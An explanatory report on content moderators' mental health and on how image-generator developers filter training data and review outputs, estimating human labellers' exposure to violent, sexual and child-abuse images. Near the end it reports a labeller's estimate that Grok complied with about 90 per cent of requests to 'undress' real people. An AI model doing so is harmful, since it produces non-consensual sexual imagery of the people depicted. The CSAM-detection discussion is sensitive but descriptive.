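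Assessments of 144 claimants, each examined once a year after the job ended, can't show how common PTSD is among moderators elsewhere or whether it lasts for life. Foxglove, a British non-profit organisation that supports the case, goes well beyond this evidence when it says that moderating Facebook "inflicts lifelong PTSD on almost everyone who moderates it".

The Kenyan and Seattle moderators differed in almost every way that might matter. The Kenyans reported seeing graphic material for roughly twice as many hours a day, earned far less and had already left the job, while the Seattle moderators were still employed and were taking part in a paid research study. It seems likely that the Kenyan group really was much more unwell, but it is harder to tell how much of that came from the images.

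### Negative thoughts, stress and avoidance

Gauthier and colleagues tested three sets of possible predictors: working conditions, personal traits, and stress and coping. They measured each link with a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the predictor tends to score half a standard deviation higher on symptoms, after allowing for the other predictors in the set.

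The strongest predictor was how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser" or "My future is bleak". Its coefficients were 0.74 in the international group and 0.72 in Seattle for depression, and 0.67 and 0.39 for PTSD symptoms. Such thoughts also predicted both conditions three months later.

This is less informative than it looks, because thinking of oneself as a failure is a symptom of depression, and bleak beliefs about oneself and the world are part of the definition of PTSD. To some extent, the researchers were using one measure of an illness to predict another measure of the same illness. The three-month analysis doesn't solve this problem, because it included negative thoughts, mental imagery and empathy but not how ill people were at the start. People who were depressed at the start and still depressed three months later would produce the same result.

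Stress in everyday life was the next most consistent predictor, with coefficients for depression of 0.46 and 0.55. Next came avoidant coping, which means dealing with a problem by drinking, denying it or giving up. It was associated with more depression in both groups, and in Seattle it also predicted PTSD symptoms three months later. Spence and DeMarco likewise found that moderators at the entertainment company who avoided problems were more distressed, while those who tackled them directly were less distressed. Here too the direction is uncertain, because drinking may make a moderator's symptoms worse, but a moderator with bad symptoms may also drink to get to sleep.

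The findings on intrusive memories are more specific to the job. International moderators reported an average of about 13 work-related intrusive memories in a fortnight. The number of memories didn't predict PTSD symptoms or depression, but how much the worst memory upset the person predicted both, with coefficients of 0.49 and 0.36 respectively. In Seattle the associations were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. A moderator who has frequent memories that aren't very upsetting may therefore be doing better than one who has a single, very upsetting memory, although that distress is again partly a symptom.

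Some associations appeared in only one group. International moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more PTSD and depressive symptoms, which is some reason to worry about secrecy agreements. International moderators who tended to think in vivid mental images also had more PTSD symptoms. In Seattle, more empathetic people were more depressed, and those who reported more daily spiritual experiences had worse PTSD symptoms. This last result didn't appear in the much larger international group. It may be chance, or people may turn to prayer when they feel bad.

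Workplace culture predicted depression but not PTSD. The researchers asked 13 questions, such as whether wellness was part of the company's culture and whether staff had access to mental health support. In both groups, people who rated the culture lower were more depressed (coefficients of -0.16 and -0.32). Depressed people may judge their employer more harshly, so this doesn't establish that poor culture causes depression, but other surveys found similar associations. In the 2024 online survey, moderators who could talk to their colleagues about distressing material scored 3.8 points lower on the CORE-10, and those who received feedback about how their work helped users scored 3.1 points lower. Those who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.5 points higher. At the entertainment company, moderators who worried that the counselling service wasn't confidential were also more distressed.

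Abdelkadir and colleagues collected accounts of conditions that none of these questionnaires covers. Some moderators had applied for jobs advertised as customer service or translation. They learned what the work was only when training began, and the training videos were mild. By then many had moved to another country and couldn't afford to move back. One moderator with an expired work permit said he panicked whenever he saw a police officer, because he expected to have to pay a bribe. On the CORE-10, his anxiety would count the same as anxiety caused by an image.

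### Does more exposure do more harm?

Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether to blame the images or the conditions in which people view them. Survey results on exposure also seem to conflict. In the 2024 online survey, moderators who saw something distressing every day scored 3.4 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who did so less than monthly, after allowing for age, sex, location and time in the job. Spence and DeMarco found a gap of 4.7 points. Abdelkadir and colleagues asked about frequency on a seven-step scale, and distress rose by 0.9 points with each step, or about five points from lowest to highest. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and how many hours a day people spent on distressing material.

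Part of the explanation is that the researchers asked different questions. Spence's surveys compared people who saw such material daily with people who rarely saw it. Gauthier's moderators mostly saw it every working day and were asked for how long. The most common answers were two hours in the international group and three in Seattle, and most people reported about four hours or less, probably because employers set limits. If nearly everyone has similar exposure, researchers can't learn much about the effects of longer exposure.

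Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that distress rises once exposure passes a threshold. Moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly had about the same level of distress as those who saw it less often, and only those who saw it daily were clearly more distressed. If so, distress might well differ little between moderators who see it for two hours a day and those who see it for four, because both groups are already past the threshold.

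This explanation works less well for Seattle, where the researchers analysed moderators and comparison workers together, so the hours ranged from almost none to many. They still found no clear link between hours and symptoms. But the analysis included only about 40 people for depression and about 33 for PTSD symptoms, too few to detect anything but a strong effect.

A result that isn't statistically significant can also be consistent with a large effect, so the study gives no evidence that long hours are safe. In the international group, each extra hour of work a day was associated with a score 0.6 points higher on the PTSD questionnaire, with a confidence interval from 0.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher. At the top of that range, someone who worked eight hours a day instead of three would score almost ten points higher, more than a third of the way to the cut-off.

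Another statistical problem is that Gauthier and colleagues put hours of exposure into the same model as distress from intrusive memories. If viewing more images causes more upsetting memories, and those lead to PTSD, then adjusting for the memories removes this effect from the estimate for hours. The coefficient for hours would then be small even if hours mattered a great deal.

The best-known argument that working conditions matter more has a similar problem. When Spence and her colleagues added coworker support, feedback and guilt about breaks to their 2024 analysis, the gap between daily and rare exposure fell from 3.4 points to 1.1 and was no longer significant. Exposure had explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in distress, and these three factors explained a further 23 per cent. The researchers concluded that the work environment is of the utmost importance in protecting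 moderators.

Good colleagues may protect moderators from the effects of harmful images, but the analysis doesn't quite show it, because the published model includes no test of whether exposure does less harm to moderators who have such colleagues. Guilt about taking breaks could also be a sign of distress, as the researchers point out. The moderators who see the worst material may also have the busiest queues and the least time to talk.

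Evidence from other occupations suggests that exposure has a real effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a review by Coenen and van der Molen that combined results from many jobs and found that people exposed to more trauma at work were more likely to have PTSD. Gauthier's interpretation is that support and management make most of the difference when exposure stays within two to four hours a day, and that exposure itself may matter more beyond that. The Kenyan moderators, at eight to ten hours a day, would be far outside the range the study covered. No published survey has compared people who do the same work for three hours a day with people who do it for eight.

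In practice, an employer controls both factors in this dispute. By setting a high quota, a company decides how many images its moderators see and whether they have time to talk to a colleague afterwards.

### Police investigators and journalists

Police officers who investigate child abuse see some of the same material as moderators but usually have more secure jobs. Woodhams and Duran cite a survey of the Internet Crimes Against Children task force in the United States, in which 25 per cent of staff reported high levels of secondary traumatic stress. The 2024 online survey compares its moderators with British police who deal with child sexual abuse material. Almost half of the moderators scored at the level associated with depression, while about a quarter of the police scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety.

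Spence and her colleagues suggest that moderators fare worse because they see far more potentially traumatic content. Other explanations are at least as plausible. One is that police officers may see an investigation end in an arrest or a child's rescue, which moderators usually don't. Another is recruitment, because the moderators came from an open online survey. At the entertainment company, where most of the staff took part, about a third reached the same level, which is much closer to the police figure.

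Studies of investigators don't isolate the effect of images either, because many investigators also meet victims and suspects. Woodhams and Duran describe a study of forensic scientists in which those who worked in the field had more secondary traumatic stress than those in laboratories, although both groups had moderate levels. This suggests that distance from the event helps but doesn't fully protect people. They also cite a study of Canadian lawyers, 13 per cent of whom had PTSD at some point in an eight-month period, so people can be badly affected by other people's trauma without reviewing images all day.

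Journalists who check violent footage are probably the closest match to moderators, because they too watch recordings of events they didn't witness in person. The research on journalists that Gauthier and colleagues cite links their work with PTSD, depression, physical symptoms and substance use. But it covers journalists in general, including those who report from disasters and wars, so it can't isolate the effect of watching footage. Gauthier and colleagues note that only a small minority of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, about 4 per cent in one large international analysis. One case among 19 moderators is consistent with that rate, but the sample is too small to rule out many others.

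### The people who leave

None of these surveys measured moderators' mental health before they started the job, so researchers can't tell whether the work made people ill or whether people who were already struggling were more likely to take it. Young workers with few other options might have had high rates of depression in any job.

The longest follow-up comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 of its moderators, most of them in Southeast Asia, whose main task was to review highly graphic material. All had access to the firm's resilience training. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50 where 22 or less is low, was 21.1 in their first three months, 21.5 after five to ten months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout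 rose slightly, and resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly.

This is evidence that not everyone who does the work deteriorates within a year or so. But the researchers all work for TaskUs, which uses a psychological test at recruitment to screen out applicants who seem likely to do badly. Participants had also been in the job for two months on average when they were first measured, so the baseline would include any harm from their first weeks.

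The sample also excludes anyone who quit within the first few months, because all 311 participants had a second measurement. Only 131 had a third. Those 131 had started with an average secondary traumatic stress score of about 20.2, and the other 180 with about 21.8 (calculated from the published averages). The difference is small, and some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but it is in the direction one would expect if people with more symptoms were more likely to leave.

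Abdelkadir and colleagues did reach people who had left the job. Among TikTok moderators in Africa, 47 per cent of the 34 former moderators had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 32 per cent of the 44 current moderators. Former Facebook and Instagram moderators had the highest rate, 78 per cent, but the study included no current moderators from those platforms. Once the researchers allowed for that and other differences, the platform made no significant difference to distress.

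The researchers interpret the gap between current and former moderators as a sign of lasting harm. It could also mean that the most distressed people quit, or that unemployment made them worse. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who hadn't, which gives some support to the unemployment explanation. But people who had left long ago were no less distressed than people who had left recently, so there was no sign of recovery with time. If former moderators are also more distressed elsewhere, surveys of current staff, which make up most of the research that found lower rates, are missing many of the worst-affected moderators.

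## Does filtering an image generator's training data expose people to harmful images?

Yes, but people need to look at only a small part of the data. A developer can train a classifier on a limited number of labelled images, then use it to sort hundreds of millions more without anyone opening them. The surveys of moderators don't cover the people who label these images, and developers rarely publish how many images labellers view. The steps in making a filter still give a rough idea of the exposure, because they show when a person has to look.

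### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

In 2022 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content because it expected a model trained on unfiltered data to produce such images on request, and sometimes in response to innocent prompts.

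OpenAI built the filter in four steps:

1. It wrote a specification of what belonged in each category.
2. It gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, meaning images that fitted the specification and images that didn't.
3. It trained classifiers on these examples and improved them through active learning. This is training in rounds, in which people label only the images likely to teach the classifier most.
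4. It ran the classifiers over the whole dataset and removed the images they flagged.

People have to view images to gather examples for training the filter and to provide labels during active learning. In the final pass, the filter can remove flagged images without a person confirming each one. A social media platform can't do this as easily because users may appeal if it removes their photographs by mistake, whereas wrongly removing one of hundreds of millions of training images makes little difference.

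The developer decides how high a classifier's score must be before an image counts as harmful. A low threshold raises recall, the share of harmful images that the classifier catches, but it also produces more false positives, harmless images marked as harmful. OpenAI preferred high recall because it could train the model on more images later, whereas it is much harder to remove something a model has already learned. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

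### Why labellers saw mostly harmless images

For part of the active learning, OpenAI's labellers checked images that the current classifier had flagged, so that the next version would produce fewer false positives. OpenAI had set the threshold to catch nearly all harmful images, even if it also flagged many harmless ones, so the labellers were "mostly labeling truly negative cases".

This is because harmful images are rare. If one image in 200 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags just one in 20 harmless images, false positives outnumber harmful images by about ten to one.

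The developer can adjust the mix of harmful and harmless images that labellers see by changing the threshold for flagging an image. With a lower threshold, more of the flagged images are harmless, so a labeller sees fewer harmful ones in an hour. But labels on obviously harmless images do little to improve the classifier, so the developer may have to pay for more labels to improve it by the same amount.

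Checking flagged images can't reveal the harmful images that the classifier misses. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the part it hadn't trained on. OpenAI then used nearest neighbour search to find the unlabelled pictures most similar to the harmful images that were repeatedly missed, and people labelled the results.

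Suppose a classifier often fails to recognise injuries in black-and-white photographs. A neighbour search would find other black-and-white photographs, some of which would also show injuries. Labellers would probably see a higher share of harmful images in this search than when they check flagged images, because the search starts from confirmed examples. OpenAI didn't publish the share for either method. It said that checking flagged images reduced the need to look at potentially harmful ones, but it made no such claim for neighbour search.

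OpenAI had enough computing power to retrain the classifiers and search the collection in minutes rather than hours or days. Extra rounds therefore take little time to run, but each one needs new labels from people.

### Exposure depends on the number of labels

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 million images, 500,000 (0.5 per cent) are harmful. A classifier flags 5 million images (5 per cent), including all the harmful ones, so one flagged image in ten is harmful. In the same example, people labelled 10,000 neighbours of harmful images that the classifier had missed in an earlier round, and half of those neighbours were harmful.

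| What people check (invented figures) | Images viewed | Harmful images among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 100,000,000 | 500,000 |
| A sample of the flagged images | 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| A random sample of the dataset | 50,000 | about 250 |
| Neighbours of missed images | 10,000 | about 5,000 |

People who label 50,000 flagged images see 1 per cent of the harmful images they would see if they checked everything. Nine in ten of the flagged images are harmless, but the labellers still see 20 times as many harmful images as they would in a random sample of the same size. The neighbour search adds a fifth as many labels but doubles the number of harmful images they see.

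If the dataset grew to a billion images with the same proportions, people checking every image would see 5 million harmful ones. People labelling 50,000 flagged images would still see about 5,000. Exposure depends on how many images people label and what share of those are harmful, not on the size of the dataset.

A moderator who sees 50 distressing posts in a shift would see 5,000 in 100 shifts, or about five months of full-time work. On these figures, labelling the flagged images for a whole filter involves about as much harmful material as one moderator sees in that time.

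Real projects could easily need more views than this. Getting three opinions on each image triples the number, and adding a category or redefining an old one may require new labels. How the images are divided among reviewers also matters, because 5,000 harmful images could mean 100 each for 50 people or several very distressing weeks for one person. But "harmful" covers a wide range here. OpenAI's sexual category would include images of consenting adults, which many labellers would find less upsetting than footage of a killing.

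The low share of harmful images also depends on the classifier being imprecise. If a better classifier flagged only 1 million images in the invented dataset, including all 500,000 harmful ones, half of the images labellers saw would be harmful. They would then view harmful images 25,000 times to produce the same 50,000 labels, unless the developer lowered the classifier's threshold for the labelling work.

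Developers have good reasons to want a more precise filter. DALL·E 2's filter threw away many harmless pictures, and it made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the remaining captions but "man" only 6 per cent less frequent. For the next model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for sub-categories such as hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more training data and reduced the bias, but each narrow filter presumably needed examples of the material it was meant to catch.

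### The 1,400 images from Sama

Before active learning can start, someone has to supply examples of the harmful images the filter should catch. This may involve few people, but nearly every image they keep is harmful. A pilot project at Sama, the outsourcing firm whose labellers also read violent and sexual text for OpenAI, shows how this kind of collecting can go wrong. OpenAI has not said what the images were for, so they may not have been examples for a filter.

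In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images to deliver to OpenAI. According to a billing document Perrigo found, OpenAI paid $787.50 for a sample batch of 1,400 images, or about 56 cents each. At the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid for the text work, that would cover exactly 63 hours, or seven of Sama's nine-hour shifts. This may be a coincidence, because the hourly rate for the image work isn't public.

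The document sorted the images by OpenAI's internal codes. Some were coded V3, for graphic death, violence or serious injury, and some C3, for extreme sexual material. Others were coded C4, for child sexual abuse, and would be illegal under US law.

Sama said its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content. It said OpenAI sent "additional instructions" that referred to "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama said its East Africa team raised concerns with executives straight away, and that the company immediately ended the pilot and gave notice on its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting.

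OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said that it had never intended anyone to collect C4 material, that its training-data filters didn't need such material and that it told its own employees to avoid it. It also said that once Sama reported the problem, it made clear that it didn't want the images, and that it didn't open them.

OpenAI first confirmed that the batch included C4 images, then said it couldn't confirm this because nobody there had looked. The most likely explanation is that it was confirming Sama's labels rather than the contents of the files. The companies still disagree, at least by implication, about whether OpenAI's instructions asked for the illegal category. Publishing the instructions would settle this, but neither company has done so.

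The reason for the cancellation is also uncertain. Four Sama employees said managers had blamed an investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook, which TIME published on 14 February. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The press coverage and the illegal images may both have contributed.

OpenAI's only explanation of the pilot's purpose was that labelling harmful images was "a necessary step" in making its AI tools safer. Neither company told Perrigo how many people had searched for the images or what support they had. If all 1,400 were harmful, the collectors saw as many harmful images as someone who labels 14,000 flagged images in the invented dataset. They would also have seen any images they found and rejected.

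### How researchers found abuse material in LAION-5B

Hash matching can find copies of known CSAM files that specialists have already examined, so a developer doesn't need to collect examples or train a classifier to detect them. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, with their captions. LAION, the German non-profit that assembled it, doesn't distribute the images, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the original sites.

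Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it doesn't use LAION, so DALL·E 2 is a separate case.

Thiel (2023), then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset for abuse material in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He explained his method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION had already scored each image by how likely it was to be unsuitable for viewing at work, and Thiel began with the highest scores. He sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that fetches each image itself.

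Thiel then passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully examine such material. They looked at the images, classified them and removed any mistakes. Thiel used the confirmed matches to search for similar images, so a false match would have led to unrelated ones. PhotoDNA checked the new candidates as well.

To look for new abuse material, Thiel also used a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. Finally, he compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC, the US reporting centre.

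The Stanford team viewed no abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Specialists therefore did have to look at some images, but at most a few thousand rather than billions.

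A labeller who opened the results of the neighbour search by hand would have seen child abuse again and again. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA identified 88 of those, or about one in 22, as known CSAM. Across LAION-5B as a whole, validated CSAM made up about one link in six million. The 88 included only 43 distinct images, so part of the search's high yield came from finding duplicates.

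*MONET* (2026) describes an open dataset that excludes any image flagged by at least one of several classifiers. After this filtering, people inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of sexual or otherwise unsuitable images and found nothing more to remove. Exposure from neighbour search therefore probably falls as the data gets cleaner, and labellers who work on the earliest rounds are likely to have the worst exposure.

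### Removing 2,236 links without opening them

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) obtained about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that does similar work, and a few thousand more from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints it had computed for the dataset in early 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links. Nobody at LAION had to open the links, because analysts elsewhere had already viewed the files.

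LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to known CSAM, because it estimates that more than half of the links no longer worked. It also argues that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true total could be two to five times what he had found. LAION's count can't rule this out, because a list of known images doesn't include abuse images that no specialist has seen.

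For other sexual material, LAION used a classifier's scores. It chose the cut-off for the stricter of its two cleaned versions by "visual inspection" of earlier copies of the dataset, and the procedure then removed about 176 million entries. LAION doesn't say how many images people inspected, but it was presumably a tiny fraction of 176 million, so people didn't have to look at most of what was removed.

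Datasets for training the filters can also contain abuse material. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity classifiers, had been available for download since 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images in NudeNet that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities or the centre already knew. The centre also found over 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it. A researcher who opened the files to check a few labels could have come across images of child abuse without warning or preparation.

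### Amazon's million matches

Exposure grows with the size of the dataset if a company has people check every image its software flags. Amazon seems to have come close to doing this in 2026.

During 2025 Amazon scanned web data for known CSAM before using it to train AI models. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley in April, Amazon (2026) said the scans had produced 1,098,047 possible matches, all of which it removed and reported to NCMEC. After "subsequent human review", it concluded that 4,376 were CSAM and 99.60 per cent were false positives, and it withdrew the 1,093,671 reports of false positives.

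Amazon had expected many mistakes. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company used "an over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who has studied how companies report AI-related abuse material, thought the original reports were probably automatic. In her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she calculates that more than 2,000 arrived per day.

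The results resemble OpenAI's account of its labelling, with an even lower share of harmful images. If people opened every match, about one in 250 of the images they saw was CSAM. At ten seconds an image, one person would have needed around 380 eight-hour shifts to review them all. But Amazon didn't say whether people opened every file. Reviewers may have checked only one copy of each duplicate or used software to narrow the list.

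OpenAI could simply discard the images its software flagged for DALL·E 2, even if some were harmless. But Amazon's matches became reports of a possible crime, and NCMEC complained that it couldn't act on them, so someone had to find out which were real. If Amazon scans twice as much data of the same kind next year, it can expect twice as many matches and twice as much CSAM for people to confirm.

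Amazon says it has since added filters that greatly reduce false positives. This should save its reviewers a lot of time. But if a person still confirms every true match, the reviewers will see just as many abuse images, and these will make up a larger share of what they review.

### What developers disclose about the labellers

OpenAI's 2022 account mentions "our labelers" but doesn't describe them further, so they could have been employees, contractors or workers at an outsourcing firm. OpenAI also didn't publish how many images they labelled, how many of those were harmful or whether it limited anyone's exposure. These omissions matter more than the technical ones because, without the number of labels, nobody can replace the invented example with a real calculation.

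OpenAI's DALL·E 3 document from the following year gives more detail about one classifier, which checked the model's output for sexualised images. Software assigned most of the labels. To set the threshold for correcting them, OpenAI took a sample of 1,024 images for manual checking, which would take about three hours at ten seconds per image. OpenAI didn't identify the people who checked them.

More recent disclosures give less detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in 2026, states that the company uses safety classifiers to keep harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. It mentions "human trainers" as one source of data for OpenAI's models, but not who labelled the images used to train those classifiers. On a separate page about child safety, OpenAI states that its internal child safety team flags CSAM, and that it uses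 those files, along with a library from Thorn, for hash matching. That page concerns misuse of OpenAI's products, so it doesn't show who labels data for the training filters.

Google, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they search their training data for CSAM. Google and OpenAI said they had found possible cases and reported them, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. Bloomberg's article doesn't cover who checks the matches at any of these companies. Amazon confirmed in its letter that people reviewed its matches, but it didn't say whether the reviewers were its own staff or what support they received.

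This is part of a wider secrecy about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found them particularly opaque about their training data. xAI and Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on safer image generators, also says that developers "usually do not disclose detailed information about training data".

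Academic researchers are more open, and their papers suggest that many filters now need few new labels from people. *Haste Makes Waste?* reuses the safety scores that came with LAION's data and tests for nudity with the NudeNet detector. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports labelling 1.5 million web photographs with four AI judges instead of people. Reusing a classifier spares labellers a second round of viewing, but makes the original labellers harder to trace, because each new paper cites the software rather than the people who labelled its training data.

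Commercial developers may still use people to label images for their filters. Women in India were still reviewing abusive material to train AI in 2026, although their work may have nothing to do with image generators. A developer could clear up much of the uncertainty, without revealing how to get round its filter, by publishing how many images people labelled for it, what share were harmful and how many people did the labelling.

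## Does checking generated images after release expose people to harmful images?

Reviewers see harmful images at this stage because users keep making pictures after release, which gives a company that checks them new cases every day. Labellers, by contrast, can stop once a training-data filter works well enough. How many harmful images reviewers see depends on how much people use the generator, what the rules allow and how often the company lets software decide alone. The published rates for OpenAI's 2022 preview of DALL·E 2 imply about one day's work for one person. At the turn of 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

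### Checks on prompts, photographs and finished pictures

The easiest way to stop a harmful picture is to block the prompt, the user's written request. For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI combined ChatGPT's refusals with blocklists and with classifiers that looked for messages that might break its rules. Refusing a prompt also protects reviewers, because no picture is made. Someone who later checks whether the refusal was right only has to read text, although Sama's labellers said that reading about abuse had scarred them too.

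Users can also upload a photograph and ask the generator to change it. Software can compare the upload with hashes of known CSAM and run a classifier on it. DALL·E 2 had upload filters and human review of questionable content in 2022, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*.

The last check is the output filter, which can block a finished picture before the user sees it. A reviewer may still look at the picture if the company wants to know whether the user was trying to break the rules or the filter blocked it by mistake.

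### When a person has to look

Software can make most of these decisions alone because a wrong refusal does little harm. The user can reword the prompt and try again. Companies have more reason to involve a person when the software is unsure or a mistake would be serious.

A company might have people review pictures with borderline scores. For example, it could block every picture that scores above 0.9, allow everything below 0.5 and send the rest to reviewers (these numbers are invented). The reviewers would then see many of the pictures that are hardest to judge, such as a sexual image of someone whose age is unclear.

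Users report pictures that the filters missed. Amazon says customers can report possible CSAM from its AI products and that its trust and safety teams prioritize those reports. Closing an account is a heavier penalty than refusing a prompt, and in the DALL·E 2 preview OpenAI had people confirm the violations that led to account closures. If a banned user appeals, another reviewer may have to open the same pictures.

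US law also requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM to report it to NCMEC, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. A report can accuse a customer of a serious crime, so it makes sense to have someone check the file first. Amazon's photo storage service has reviewers verify each hash match, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. But when Amazon scanned AI training data, it reported the matches before people checked them.

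### DALL·E 2's first 3 million pictures

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. The following month, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that these users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations.

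If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, the numbers would be:

- 3,000,000 × 0.0005 = 1,500 flagged images
- 1,500 × 0.30 = 450 confirmed violations

These figures are upper limits, because users presumably discarded many of their pictures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* reports 450 violations, but it gets that number by applying OpenAI's rate to every image generated. The number also leaves out any violations the software failed to flag, so it is a better measure of the reviewers' workload than of how many harmful pictures people made.

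At 20 seconds per image, one person could check 1,500 images in a little over eight hours. Many of the violations may not have been disturbing, because OpenAI's rules banned political content as well as violent and sexual images, according to its *DALL·E 2* page.

OpenAI (2022) reported that by September 2022 more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, which could have lengthened the review queue. The table applies the preview's maximum rates to 2 million images a day and to two larger, hypothetical volumes.

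| Images made per day | Flagged (0.05%) | Confirmed (30% of flagged) | Eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (DALL·E 2, September 2022) | 1,000 | 300 | 0.7 |
| 20 million (invented) | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7 |
| 100 million (invented) | 50,000 | 15,000 | 35 |

If rates stay constant, generating ten times as many images gives people ten times as many violations to look at, whereas the human review needed to filter training data doesn't grow with the number of images generated.

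Even the largest queue here would need far fewer reviewers than a big social network employs. But nearly one in three of the images they opened would break the rules, whereas Telus estimated that distressing material makes up less than 5 per cent of what its moderators review. The comparison is loose because some images that break the rules, such as banned political cartoons, wouldn't distress many people. Still, for a small team that sees only flagged images, a larger share of the work could be distressing than it is for a content moderator.

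### Looser rules and uploaded photographs

The preview's rates came from invited users under strict rules, and there is little reason to expect them to hold elsewhere.

A permissive company may flag fewer pictures, because fewer break its rules, but the decisions get harder. A classifier can settle most cases if a company bans all nudity, but somebody has to decide which images are acceptable if it allows some. Musk said that in the United States, Grok's adult settings would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". To apply that rule, a reviewer has to look at a nude image and judge whether the person is an adult and whether the person is real. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, told Business Insider (2025) that a company without a hard line "will have a more complex problem with more gray areas".

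Photo editing also raises the question of whether the person in the picture agreed, which a reviewer can't tell from the picture alone. It also lets users upload illegal files. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI attributed the rise partly to new features that accepted image uploads and partly to user growth, and said it had added capacity to review reports.

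Growth in use explains only some of this increase. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, while the number of pieces of content OpenAI reported rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. Uploads probably account for part of the rest, and better detection may too.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists a higher total again for January to June 2026, with 126,597 reports about 126,226 pieces of content. The reports cover uploads and requests as well as any illegal output, so the total doesn't show how many harmful pictures OpenAI's models made. It also doesn't show how many of the files an OpenAI employee opened.

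### xAI's labellers

xAI has the best-documented case of staff who had to look at what users made. Its "human data" team oversees hundreds of data labellers, whom the company calls AI tutors. They label Grok's outputs so that later versions improve, which means that much of what they see depends on what users ask for.

In spring 2025, xAI gave members of this team a waiver asking them to pledge to work with sexual, violent and other offensive content. It included a warning that such content "may be disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained a copy for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, and two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver. xAI evidently expected the work to put some people under strain. Human resources later told the team to ask job candidates whether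 they would be comfortable with explicit material.

xAI had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, according to three of the Post's sources. The purpose was to avoid teaching Grok to produce it, but the rule also meant that labellers could move on to the next item. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. One, who worked on the image generator, was told that it was fine to label AI-generated nude images of people. The same worker often came across requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time.

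This change probably increased exposure. Labellers now had to study pictures they could previously have skipped, and if their labels made Grok better at generating sexual images, users had more reason to request such images.

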